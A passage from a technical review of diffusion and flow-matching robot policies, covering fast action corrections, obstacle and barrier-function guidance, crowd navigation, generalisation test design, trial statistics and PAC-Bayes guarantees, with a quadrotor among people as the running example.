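Here $\tilde a_h$ is the nearly finished action, $o_h$ is the current observation, $\hat v$ is the predicted correction and $\kappa$ is the step size. The correction takes 2 milliseconds, while the full model takes about 80. At 20 actions per second and 16 actions per chunk, the formula for average delay gives 480 milliseconds for ordinary GR00T and 27 milliseconds with feedback.

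Ji and colleagues tested the corrections in three simulated tasks, where the robot had to grasp a toy that kept changing speed and direction or drop a ball into a moving cup. The corrections raised average success from 27.5% to 85.0%, but performance fell sharply when they were run less often. The ordinary model had trained on the same demonstrations with moving targets, so a lack of such training does not explain its failures. With a different base model, π0, the gain was smaller, from 41.7% to 57.5%, and one of the three tasks did not improve.

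Even with fast updates, the policies still needed suitable training data. When the targets moved at speeds outside the training range, the success rate with feedback dropped from 80% to 50% in one grasping task and from 100% to 57.5% in the ball task. Some of that drop may be because the new speeds are harder for any policy.

On a real arm, average success over three tasks rose from 53.3% to 73%, but one of those tasks was static. None of the tests involved avoiding an obstacle, and a correction at the last denoising step may be too small for that. Ji and colleagues note that the correction may fail when the original action chunk is far from a valid solution. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues found that the earlier, noisier steps of a diffusion policy determine the route, so a late correction might move the drone a little further from a person but probably could not reroute it around the person's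 other side.

### Refreshing a chunk continuously

Park and Tulsiani (2026), in *πR²*, give each action in the chunk its own noise level. Actions that are about to run are clean, and those furthest in the future are pure noise. If the robot executes $d$ actions during one computation and the chunk has $H$ positions, the level at position $p$ is

$$\tau_p=\begin{cases}1 & p<d\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{p-d}{H-2d} & d\le p<H-d\\[2pt] 0 & p\ge H-d,\end{cases}$$

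where 1 means clean and 0 means pure noise. Each computation performs one denoising step on the whole chunk. The next $d$ actions become clean and go to the robot, everything moves forward, and $d$ new noisy positions join the end. Each action therefore takes shape over many computations, with newer observations each time. The actions already on their way to the robot stay fixed at the front, so later ones continue smoothly from them.

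The policy also separates its inputs by how quickly it can process them. Joint positions and contact forces are quick, so every denoising step uses fresh readings. Camera images pass through a large vision-language network, which runs in the background and supplies its results later. On a real arm with a GR00T model, the system usually updated every 40 milliseconds, compared with 160 to 200 milliseconds for ordinary flow-matching versions.

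Across four tasks, including catching a falling book, the new policy succeeded in 49 of 80 trials, while the strongest baseline succeeded in 32. In one task, the new policy stopped increasing its grip at about 50 newtons, while the baseline reached about 120 newtons and dropped the book.

These gains came largely from faster responses to touch. The 40-millisecond figure does not apply to camera images, so the robot would react more slowly to an approaching person. On a drone, the same design might help more with gusts, which motion sensors detect quickly.

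Keeping motion continuous between chunks can slow reactions. Park and Tulsiani found that the baseline, training-time real-time chunking, tended to continue its recent motion when it should have recovered from a mistake, because it holds the actions already under way fixed. Their method also fixes these actions, but its computations are shorter, so it fixes fewer of them.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LAGO Policy*, address continuity in a diffusion policy without a vision-language model. They give the network the actions that remain from the old chunk as an optional input, and combine its noise predictions with and without them:

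$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

A larger $w$ makes the new chunk follow the old one more closely. During training, Shi and colleagues randomly shift the old actions in time, because the computing delay on a real robot varies. Over eight real tasks, their policy succeeded in 127 of 160 trials and an ordinary diffusion policy in 85. The comparison also includes a separate motion-smoothing step, and it tests smooth execution more than reactions to a changing scene.

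### Steering around known obstacles

The obstacle guidance of Wang and colleagues uses a cost based on the signed distance $\phi(p)$ from a position $p$ to the nearest obstacle's surface, which is negative inside the obstacle:

$$J(p)=\left[\max(0,-\phi(p))\right]^2 .$$

The cost is zero until the planned path enters an obstacle, so any safety margin has to be included in the obstacle's outline. The method also adds up costs at points between successive positions, because a path can cut through an obstacle even if both ends of a step are clear.

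Wang and colleagues kept every obstacle fixed and measured its position by hand. Collision-free success fell from 18 of 20 trials with one obstacle to 8 of 20 with four. Guidance also slowed the policy from 4.10 to 2.16 computations per second, so each chunk of actions took about 0.46 seconds to compute instead of 0.24. The arm executed eight actions from each chunk at 1 Hz, which took eight seconds, and a pedestrian could have walked 12 metres before the next observation.

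Using the same cost function with a person's current position could make things worse. If a person is crossing from left to right, the lowest-cost correction may send the drone to the right, where the person will be a moment later. The cost for each future action needs to use the person's forecast position at the time of that action.

Avoiding an obstacle can also take a policy outside its training data. Shi and colleagues added obstacles to four real-world tasks and ran five trials of each method per task. The diffusion policy alone succeeded in 5 of 20 trials. Moving only the colliding actions to the nearest free positions raised this to 10, but often left the arm in states unlike those in the training data. In one case, the arm swerved upward, and the gripper then opened and tipped over a teapot.

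Shi and colleagues' full method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. It predicts where the next interaction with an object should take place, plans a complete path there, and returns control to the policy near the goal, where states resemble those in the policy's demonstrations. They do not report any moving obstacles in these trials.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is at least zero when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Trajectory Planning with CBF-guided Diffusion Model for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, use

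$$h(x)=\lVert p-c\rVert^2-r^2$$

for a spherical obstacle with centre $c$ and radius $r$, where $p$ is the drone's position. A controller has to choose commands so that

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\gamma\le1 .$$

From a safe start, $h$ can then shrink towards zero but never become negative.

The condition limits how fast a drone may approach. With $r=1$ metre, $\gamma=0.2$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, a drone 3 metres from the centre may approach at up to 2.8 m/s. At 1.5 metres the limit is 0.86 m/s.

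If the obstacle moves, $h(x_{k+1})$ has to use the obstacle's next position. Suppose a person is 1.5 metres from the drone and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. To satisfy the condition, the drone has to back away at 0.64 m/s or more. If the controller treats the person as static, it may allow the drone to fly forward at 0.86 m/s, which would shrink the distance between them at 2.36 m/s.

Yang and colleagues used the condition to guide a diffusion planner for aerobatic flight. They trained it on 2,000 expert trajectories and tested it in simulation on 200 trajectories with three to five spheres. A flight succeeded if it avoided every sphere, stayed within 2 metres of a reference path and ended within 1 metre of the target.

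| Obstacles given to the network | Barrier guidance | Collisions | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 12.0% | 29.5% |
| Yes | Moderate | 2.0% | 31.5% |
| No | None | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| No | Moderate | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| No | Strong | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| No | Strong, with a smoother penalty | 0.0% | 42.0% |

The usual safety proof for barrier functions does not apply here, because guidance only penalises violations and the denoising steps can still produce them. A true collision rate of about 1.5% could still produce zero collisions in 200 trials. The setting without collisions also had fewer successes than the one with an 8.5% collision rate, because its paths strayed further from the reference.

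All the spheres were static, and the planner knew their exact positions and sizes. Each plan covered six seconds, which is too long to follow without updates when people are walking nearby, but Yang and colleagues report no computing times.

### Combining separately trained planners

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition*, train separate diffusion models for different obstacles and combine them when the robot runs. Each model defines an energy $E$, a number that is low for good trajectories, and predicts noise as the gradient of that energy. Energies can be added, and so can their gradients. With $\epsilon_0$ as the prediction when the model receives no obstacle, and $\epsilon_i$ as the prediction for obstacle $i$, the combined prediction is

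$$\epsilon=\epsilon_0+\sum_i\nu_i\,(\epsilon_i-\epsilon_0).$$

The weight $\nu_i$ sets the influence of obstacle $i$. A filter then rejects any of the eight candidate trajectories that collide or turn too sharply, and chooses the remaining one with the lowest cost. NavDP also chooses among several routes, but uses a learned score.

In a static scene with 1,045 starting positions, the planner found no acceptable trajectory in 0.57% of cases. The combined rate of planning failures and collisions while following the plan was 8.80%. Planning took 0.21 seconds on average.

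Mao and colleagues also tested the method with a moving obstacle, a vehicle driving in a straight line at 0.4 m/s. The planner received the vehicle's whole future path. One of the combined models had trained on that same path, so the motion was not new, although its combination with the static scene was.

With the best weights, the planner found a trajectory from all 79 starting positions in each of two such scenes. Planning took 0.62 to 0.65 seconds on average, long enough for a pedestrian to walk almost a metre. With the worst weights, planning failed in 69.62% of cases and took 13 seconds on average.

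A small real car avoided the vehicle from three starting points in each scene, although its smallest clearance was only 3 cm. CoBL-Diffusion, a 2024 planner cited by Mao and colleagues, also uses barrier functions in dynamic environments.

### A diffusion policy trained among moving people

*Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026) addresses both missing experience and delay. Its policy receives the current positions of nearby people and constant-velocity forecasts of their movement over the next 1.25 seconds. It predicts five velocity commands but executes only one before updating, so it receives new information every 0.25 seconds.

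Li and Garcke first trained the policy by behaviour cloning on about 3,000 simulated episodes, using ORCA, a rule-based method for avoiding collisions, as the expert. They then improved it over about 12 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method. Here, the method treats each denoising step as a decision. When an executed action leads to a better result than expected, training makes all the denoising steps that produced it more likely and gives the most credit to the last ones.

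The tests put 20 people in a square 12 metres wide, a density of about 0.14 people per square metre. Their maximum walking speeds ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. They ignored the robot and often changed destination. The tests counted the robot leaving the square as a collision.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| ORCA, the expert | 47.0% |
| CrowdNav++, a reinforcement learning policy | 74.5% |
| Diffusion policy predicting one action | 73.7% |
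| Diffusion policy predicting five actions | 84.7% |

The diffusion policy did much better than the expert it first copied, so reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of its success. Generating actions by diffusion was not enough to beat CrowdNav++. The gain came from predicting several actions. Because the robot executed only one of them, the stability theorem for long executed chunks cannot explain this gain.

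In the original version of the benchmark, which had no boundaries, the success rate was 90.6%. But in about a fifth of those successes, the robot left the square, which let it avoid the densest part of the crowd.

Li and Garcke tested only one crowd density, and only in simulation. The results do not show how performance would change in a denser crowd or with the errors of a real people-tracking system.

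### Choosing how many actions to execute

For the quadrotor, suppose the planned path leaves 0.6 metres of clearance beyond the size of the drone and the person. If the policy treats people as static, the clearance has to cover everything a person can walk before the next chunk takes effect:

$$v\,(T_{\text{update}}+N\Delta)\le 0.6\text{ m},$$

where $N$ is the number of executed actions. With $v=1.5$ m/s, $T_{\text{update}}=0.1$ s and $\Delta=0.1$ s, $N$ can be at most 3.

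A velocity forecast allows longer chunks because the clearance then has to cover only the forecast's error. If a person can speed up, slow down or turn with an acceleration of 1 m/s², they can end up about 0.4 metres from their forecast position after 0.9 seconds. With the typical sensor error of 12 cm added, the total is still below 0.6 metres, so the original eight actions would be acceptable. This calculation leaves out the time the drone needs to change direction.

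Executing fewer actions per chunk also has drawbacks. In the earlier stability example, the drone's offset grew when it executed four actions and shrank when it executed eight. Wu and colleagues' robot could not pick up a cube when it replaced its chunks too often.

As a compromise based on the event-triggered approach, the drone could normally execute eight actions but start a new chunk early if a person's measured position differs from the forecast by more than, say, 20 cm. This would require a separate people tracker that runs faster than the policy. The policy would also need training or guidance that uses the forecasts, because an early update does not help if the new chunk repeats the same mistake.

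## Designing tests of generalisation

The best number of actions for the quadrotor to execute before replanning depends on the wind, the sensor errors and how fast people walk. These conditions may interact, so calculations that treat each one separately cannot determine that number. Engineers have to fly the policy under controlled conditions, repeating the flights enough times to distinguish real effects from chance.

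A test needs a precise claim, such as "the policy crashes in fewer than 5% of flights in crosswinds of up to 4 m/s". The stated conditions define the deployment distribution $Q$, and the crash rate is the deployment cost $C_Q$.

### A factorial test in simulated wind

*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) provides a good model for such tests, although it did not test a diffusion policy. In its simulator, a proportional-derivative controller flies a 2.59 kg quadrotor, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning adds corrections to the thrust and torque commands. A separate network estimates the wind from the quadrotor's motion and commands, and the policy receives this estimate. Setting the corrections to zero leaves only the proportional-derivative controller, so comparing flights with and without them isolates what the policy adds.

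They used a factorial design, which includes every combination of the chosen settings. For flights at constant altitude, this gave

$$5\text{ flight patterns}\times5\text{ wind speeds}\times3\text{ turbulence levels}\times3\text{ seeds}=225\text{ episodes}.$$

A similar test of climbing flights used 4 patterns and 4 wind speeds across 144 episodes. Every wind speed occurs equally often with every pattern, so a difficult pattern cannot make one wind speed look worse than another.

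The controllers flew matched episodes, with identical replayed wind, sensor noise and random seeds. Matching saves trials. If two controllers' errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $r$ across $n$ episodes, the variance of their average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}.$$

If the results of matched episodes have a correlation of $r=0.8$, a matched test needs a fifth as many episodes as an unmatched one. For a diffusion policy, engineers should also fix the random draws used in denoising, or repeat each episode with several different sets of draws.

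These are the typical (root-mean-square) distances from the planned path at constant altitude:

| Wind speed | Baseline controller | Policy with wind inputs set to zero | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.56 m | 0.51 m |
| 6 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.66 m | 0.53 m |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.84 m | 0.59 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.48 m | 1.18 m | 0.76 m |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 m | 1.68 m | 1.03 m |

The full policy reduced the error by 48.0% on average (95% confidence interval 43.3% to 52.4%) and beat the baseline in all 225 episodes. In the climbing flights, it reduced the horizontal error by 39.5% and beat the baseline in all 144.

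The middle column separates the effect of the wind estimate from that of the other corrections. By this measure, the estimate accounted for 47.6% of the improvement. But an input of zero represents calm air, so the policy received false information about the wind rather than none. A policy trained without any wind input might perform better than the middle column shows, so the test may overstate the estimate's contribution.

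The climbing flights provided a check on the comparison, because an estimate of horizontal wind should help the drone hold its horizontal position but not its height. At 9 m/s the estimate accounted for 48% of the horizontal improvement, and across all the climbing flights it contributed nothing to height control. An apparent improvement in height control would have suggested a flaw in the comparison.

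The 48.0% improvement weights every wind speed equally, but in real weather some speeds are more common than others. If half of the flights at a site met winds of 4 m/s, 30% met 6 m/s, 15% met 8 m/s and 5% met 10 m/s, the same measurements would give an improvement of about 30%. The seeds vary only the wind and sensor noise, so the confidence interval does not cover variation between training runs.

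### Choosing ranges and severities

Al Tasim and Sun trained the policy in winds of 3 to 12 m/s and also tested it in 90 further episodes at 13, 14 and 15 m/s. The policy's average error in these episodes was 1.30 m, compared with 5.19 m for the baseline, a reduction of 74.9%. Much of that reduction came from a few flights in which the baseline lost the drone. The baseline's worst error was 47 m, compared with 3.8 m for the policy. The policy's own error is more informative here than the percentage reduction, which can grow just because the baseline fails.

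The test range may also be less new than it looks. The stated speeds apply at a height of 10 metres, and wind strengthens with height $z$ as

$$U(z)=U_{10}\left(\frac{z}{10\text{ m}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly it strengthens. In one example flight, a stated 6 m/s became 9.6 m/s at the drone's altitude. At the same ratio, 12 m/s becomes 19.2 m/s and 15 m/s becomes 24 m/s, but the simulator capped the mean wind at 20 m/s. The drone would then meet wind only 4% stronger than in training. The cap probably did not apply in every flight, since the reduction in error kept growing, from 68.7% at 13 m/s to 78.5% at 15 m/s. Even so, the wind-estimating network had trained in winds of up to 20 m/s at altitude, so the test was not outside its range at all.

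A held-out range has to be new to every trained part of the system. Engineers should define it by what reaches the robot, such as the wind speed at the drone.

Within a range, the test points should be closest together where performance changes fastest. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models on a simulated two-armed robot, first in clean scenes and then with 6 to 15 extra objects in the arms' way. For the flow-matching model π0.5, the rate of success without a harmful collision fell by 16 percentage points between zero and six extra objects, then changed little up to 15. Most of the decline therefore came before six objects, but there were no tests with one to five.

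### Testing changes together

A full test of the quadrotor might use four wind speeds, four position offsets and four walking speeds. Running each of the 64 combinations with 20 seeds would take 1,280 simulated flights. Varying one condition at a time would take only 200 flights but would miss any interaction between conditions.

Interactions are likely near obstacles. Suppose the planned path leaves 30 cm of clearance. A 20 cm position offset alone is safe, and so is a 17 cm drift caused by wind, but if both push the drone the same way it hits the obstacle. For two changes that are each either absent (0) or present (1), the interaction is

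$$I=(C_{11}-C_{10})-(C_{01}-C_{00}),$$

where $C_{10}$, for example, is the crash rate with only the first change present. In this case $I=1$, although neither change causes a crash by itself.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports a possible interaction between two changes in tests on a simulated robot arm. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of trials when the fit and position of openings changed, and in 92.5% when objects had new colours. If the two changes caused failures independently, about 65% of trials with both should have succeeded, but only 12.5% did.

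The combined changes may have made seven of the eight tasks nearly impossible for any policy, so this result may not be purely an interaction effect. All five policies in the comparison scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on this combination, close to what a policy would score if it always succeeded at one task and failed the other seven. Human reviewers checked the 1,648 scenes with a single change, but that count does not include the combinations. A test of combined changes should therefore include an expert with full information, to confirm that the task is still possible.

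### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Many of the real flight results so far, such as five successes in five flights, are therefore consistent with frequent failures. The limits also assume that each trial is drawn independently from $Q$, so twenty flights past one pillar give little evidence about flights past other pillars.

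Twenty trials per setting, the number in the cotraining study, is common in robotics. Suppose one policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and another in 10 of 20. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the policies are equally good and the total number of successes is fixed. That probability is 0.33. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

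$$0.70-0.50\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{20}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{20}}=0.20\pm0.30 .$$

Suppose one policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and another in 10 of 20. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide: the first policy could be 10 percentage points worse or 50 points better. If the true success rates were 70% and 50%, engineers would need about 93 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

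Matched trials are of limited help with so few flights, because only trials in which one policy succeeds and the other fails provide evidence of a difference. If one policy succeeds 14 times and the other 10, the best case is four such trials, all favouring the same policy. The probability of that happening by chance is $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$. With six such trials, all favouring the same policy, it would be 0.03.

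All these calculations assume that engineers chose the policy before the test. If they test ten policies and report the best one, luck inflates its score. To correct for this, they can retest that policy on new conditions or use a bound that accounts for the selection, such as the PAC-Bayes bounds in the next section.

### When a test finds no difference

*FlightDiffusion* (Serpiva, Lykov and colleagues, 2025) compared a drone's performance in simulation and reality. The diffusion model generates a first-person video of the coming flight instead of actions, so the system is not a diffusion policy. Software reconstructs the camera's path from the video, and the drone follows it. The drone attempted nine manoeuvres, such as passing through a tunnel and landing, 20 times in each setting. It succeeded in 113 of 180 trials in simulation (62.8%) and 111 of 180 in reality (61.7%).

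An analysis of variance gave $p=0.541$ for the difference, and Serpiva and colleagues concluded that performance in the two settings was statistically equivalent. The p-value does not support that conclusion. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in 54% of such experiments, but a small experiment can easily give the same p-value when the rates differ.

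A confidence interval is more useful. Their paired t-test over the nine manoeuvres gave $t=0.318$, so the standard error is $1.11/0.318\approx3.5$ percentage points. With eight degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is

$$1.11\pm2.31\times3.5\approx-7\text{ to }+9\text{ points}.$$

The interval relies on the t-test because the published analysis of variance appears to contain an error. For nine manoeuvres in two settings, the two tests should give the same p-value, with $F=t^2\approx0.10$ and eight error degrees of freedom, but the paper gives $F=0.394$ and 16 degrees of freedom.

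To show that two success rates are nearly equal, engineers should first choose the largest difference they would accept. They can claim equality within that margin if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. Here the interval is about −5.4 to +7.6 points, so the data support equality within 10 points but not within 5. This applies to the average over these nine manoeuvres, not to each one. If the true rates are equal, engineers would need about 1,600 unmatched flights in each setting to have an 80% chance of showing equality within 5 points.

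### Combining real and simulated trials

Few laboratories can run that many real flights. Simulated trials are easier to run in large numbers, but their average result is biased if the simulator is too easy or too hard. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of real trials to correct that bias.

They draw $n+N$ environments from the conditions of interest and simulate the policy in all of them. In a random $n$ of them they also test the real robot. Let $f_i$ be the simulated score and $Y_i$ the real score in environment $i$. The estimate of the average real score is

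$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i}_{\text{average in simulation}} .$$

The simulated average has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[f]$ and the correction has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[f]$, so their sum is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ however inaccurate the simulator is. Badithela and colleagues then calculate a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

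With many simulations, the width of the interval depends mainly on how much $Y_i-f_i$ varies. The simulator therefore helps if it predicts which environments are difficult, even if its scores are always too high. If these differences vary more than the real scores, the simulator makes the estimate worse.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. They measured how well it handled about 120 other objects on a real arm, with partial credit for a successful grasp. Each estimate used 60 of these objects, with five real trials per object, and simulations of 700 more objects. On average, the real score was 0.246 and the matching simulated score was 0.188, a difference of 0.058. Adding this difference to the average over all simulations, 0.175, gives a corrected estimate of 0.233.

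The variance of the differences was 0.054, about half of the 0.104 for the real scores, and the width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimate that the method reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval this narrow by over 25%. For π0, a flow-matching model, the saving was over 20% when the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. In an easier set of trials, where π0 almost always succeeded on the real arm, the correlation was −0.05 and the method saved no trials.

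The researchers made the simulator more predictive by using the same random seed for the policy in simulation and in the real world, and by averaging 20 simulations from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

The guarantee requires that the extra simulated environments come from the same distribution as the real ones. In these experiments, the extra objects came from a separate online collection. In simulation, π0 scored an average of 0.772 on them, compared with 0.820 on copies of the real objects. This difference lowers the estimate by almost 5 percentage points for a reason unrelated to the policy. For a drone, engineers could avoid the problem by drawing all the wind conditions from one set of measurements and reproducing a random subset in real flights.

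### Current test suites for robot arms

Researchers have built several suites of ready-made disturbances, mostly for vision-language-action models. Three of them extend LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many models now succeed more than 90% of the time. LIBERO-Plus varies seven categories of conditions before each trial, including camera position, lighting and the robot's starting pose. The first LIBERO-Pro showed that models relied on memorised behaviour when objects, starting positions or instructions changed.

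*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests policies with 22 kinds of change that begin before a trial and 20 that begin during it, such as moving the target, blocking the arm's path or repeating an old action chunk. The average success rates of 17 policies ranged from 33.9% to 71.2% with changes made before the trial, and from 35.3% to 81.8% with changes made during it. MolmoAct2 scored highest in the first group, and LingBot-VA, which also predicts how the scene will develop, scored highest in the second.

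*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy-induced shift. Recorded actions are replayed to lead a simulated arm off course, for example by making it drop or displace an object. The policy under test then takes over and tries to finish the original task. The recordings come from failed trials, from policies with random errors added to their actions, and from a human operator.

The policies rank differently by recovery rate than by success in ordinary LIBERO trials. UnifoLM, which generates actions by diffusion, succeeded in 98.8% of ordinary trials but had a recovery rate of 48.0%. π0.5 succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary trials and had the highest recovery rate of the six policies, 64.4%. The next table shows success rates for the four policies tested in all three suites. Two of them, Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM, build on models that generate video.

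| Policy | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes before the task | LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes during the task | RoboRecover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 66.7% | 73.8% | 64.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 82.2% | 70.8% | 72.2% | 52.1% |
| Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 54.0% |
| π0 | 53.6% | 38.6% | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Fast-WAM has the lowest score of the four models on LIBERO-Plus but the second highest on RoboRecover. Its 1.9-point lead over Cosmos Policy on RoboRecover has a 95% interval of −4.7 to +8.3 points, so their order is uncertain. However, Cosmos Policy clearly does not keep the 31-point lead it has on LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus scores come from several publications, which may have used different versions of the models. A second run of π0, for example, scored 69.4%.

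A test built from one policy's failures is unfair to that policy. On a second platform, RoboTwin, policies recovered in only 15% to 20% of the situations that came from their own failures, whereas the best other policy recovered in 58% to 70%. Li, Zhao and colleagues also kept only situations from which a group of four reference policies recovered in 10% to 90% of trials, so the scores rank policies on moderately difficult cases and do not estimate how often a robot recovers in ordinary use.

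The method of averaging can change which model ranks first. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA leads with 59.5% when every situation has equal weight, but Fast-WAM leads with 55.6% when every type of error has equal weight. LIBERO-Plus runs each variant once and averages over all of them (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RoboSeed*), so categories with more variants have more influence on the score.

RoboPRO comes closest to testing flight among obstacles. It places objects in the space the arms would normally sweep through and counts collisions separately from task success. A collision means moving another object by more than 1 cm, turning it by more than 0.1 radians, or pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. In cluttered scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 61% of trials but did so without a collision in only 48%. For π0 the figures were 47% and 33%, and for X-VLA 40% and 28%.

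These models had been trained on cluttered scenes. When Li, Eret and colleagues trained π0.5 only on clean scenes, its success rate on a subset of 12 tasks was 71% in clean scenes and 24% in cluttered ones. When they used the same number of demonstrations but half were in cluttered scenes, the success rates were 78% and 50%, respectively.

In RoboPRO, by contrast, π0.5 gained four points under visual changes, which were slight blur, different lighting and image shifts of up to five pixels. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes to the camera's position, its field of view or the image quality reduced the score of another version of π0.5 from 93.3% to 43.3%. A claim that a policy tolerates visual changes is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how large they were.

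A high score can also come from training on the same kinds of disturbance used in the test. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations with five kinds of change, including blocked paths. On tasks left out of the fine-tuning, π0.5's success rate with a blocked path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. To measure generalisation to new kinds of change, researchers would have to leave some kinds out of training.

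### What the arm suites leave out about flight

None of these suites includes wind or any other steady external force. LIBERO-Pro2.0 does not vary mass, inertia, friction or damping, and it displaces the robot by resetting its joints instead of pushing it. Its scores are therefore almost no use for judging how well a policy handles a shift in dynamics.

A robot arm can stop safely, and in LIBERO-Pro2.0, pausing after a disturbance raised the success rates of four of five policies by 19 to 28 percentage points. A drone that pauses still has to hold its position against the wind, and its battery keeps draining. RoboPRO allows light contact, but contact is more dangerous for a drone, because a rotor that touches a pillar can end the flight.

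Al Tasim and Sun tested wind and RoboPRO includes obstacles, but neither combines the two. A test for the quadrotor in the hall needs both, along with drifting position errors and people walking. As in RoboRecover, some flights could start from positions where earlier policies had gone off course. The simulator would then have to replay the wind as well as the commands, because the same commands would take the drone somewhere else in different wind.

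## Mathematical guarantees for new environments

A test covers a limited number of halls and wind conditions, but the drone will later fly in others. Engineers can sometimes use the drone's costs in the environments they have to calculate an upper limit on its average cost in new ones. The main tool is PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory, which originally bounded the errors that classifiers and other predictors make on new data.

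### Treating each environment as a data point

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) adapted these bounds to robots by treating each environment as a data point and the cost of a whole run in that environment as the loss on that point. The environment again includes obstacles and gusts.

Treating each environment as one data point avoids a common difficulty with robot data, which is that successive states of one flight depend on each other. Whole environments can be drawn independently, and the cost of each flight already includes any errors that compound during it. However, a thousand flights through one hall count as only one data point for a claim about new halls.

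The bound applies when the robot draws its policy at random from a distribution $P$ before each run. Engineers fix a prior distribution over policies, $P_0$, before they see the $N$ training environments, then use those environments to choose $P$. $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ are the distributions of environments in training and deployment.

Let $C_S(P)$ be the average cost in the training environments and $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ the expected cost in new environments from $\mathcal D$, with all costs between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of training environments,

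$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\le C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $P$ has moved from the prior. It is zero if the two are the same. If the prior gives equal weight to 50 policies and $P$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\ln 50\approx3.9$.

Suppose the average training cost is 0.10, with $N=1000$, a KL divergence of 20 and $\delta=0.01$. The bound is

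$$0.10+\sqrt{\frac{20+8.75}{2000}}\approx0.22 .$$

If a crash is scored as 1 and a safe flight as 0, the engineers can be 99% confident that the crash rate in new environments is at most 22%. With 4,000 environments, the second term would fall from 0.12 to 0.06. Majumdar and colleagues also use a tighter version of the bound, which needs a numerical solver and gives 19% here.

The bound holds for every choice of $P$ at once, and its KL term accounts for selection, so engineers can compare many policies on the same environments and keep the best. But the bound limits only the average cost. A policy with an average cost of 0.10 could crash in every hall with glass walls if one hall in ten has them.

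### Bounds beside measured costs

Majumdar and colleagues first simulated a wheeled robot driving among 20 to 40 cylinders. The robot measured distances in 20 directions and steered by a weighted sum of the inverse distances. In one version they chose among 50 fixed sets of weights, and in another they adjusted ten numbers freely. In a separate simulation, a neural network used depth images to choose how a robot arm should grasp an object. They scored a collision or failed grasp as 1 and any other outcome as 0.

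| Task | Training environments | Bound on cost | Measured cost in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Obstacles, ten free numbers | 100 | 0.224 | 0.075 |
| Grasping, neural network | 2,000 | 0.294 | 0.180 |

All the bounds hold with 99% confidence. With 100 training environments, the more flexible obstacle policy had better measured performance but a looser bound, probably because it had moved further from its prior. In the grasping task, the same network succeeded on 82% of new objects when trained with the KL term and 78% without it, so the term also reduced overfitting.

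Majumdar and colleagues flew a 75 g drone past obstacles in a netted area. They chose among 100 simple steering policies using 1,000 simulated environments, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. This is consistent with the guarantee but does not confirm it, because a drone with a true success rate of 72% could also plausibly succeed 18 times.

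### Generative models as priors

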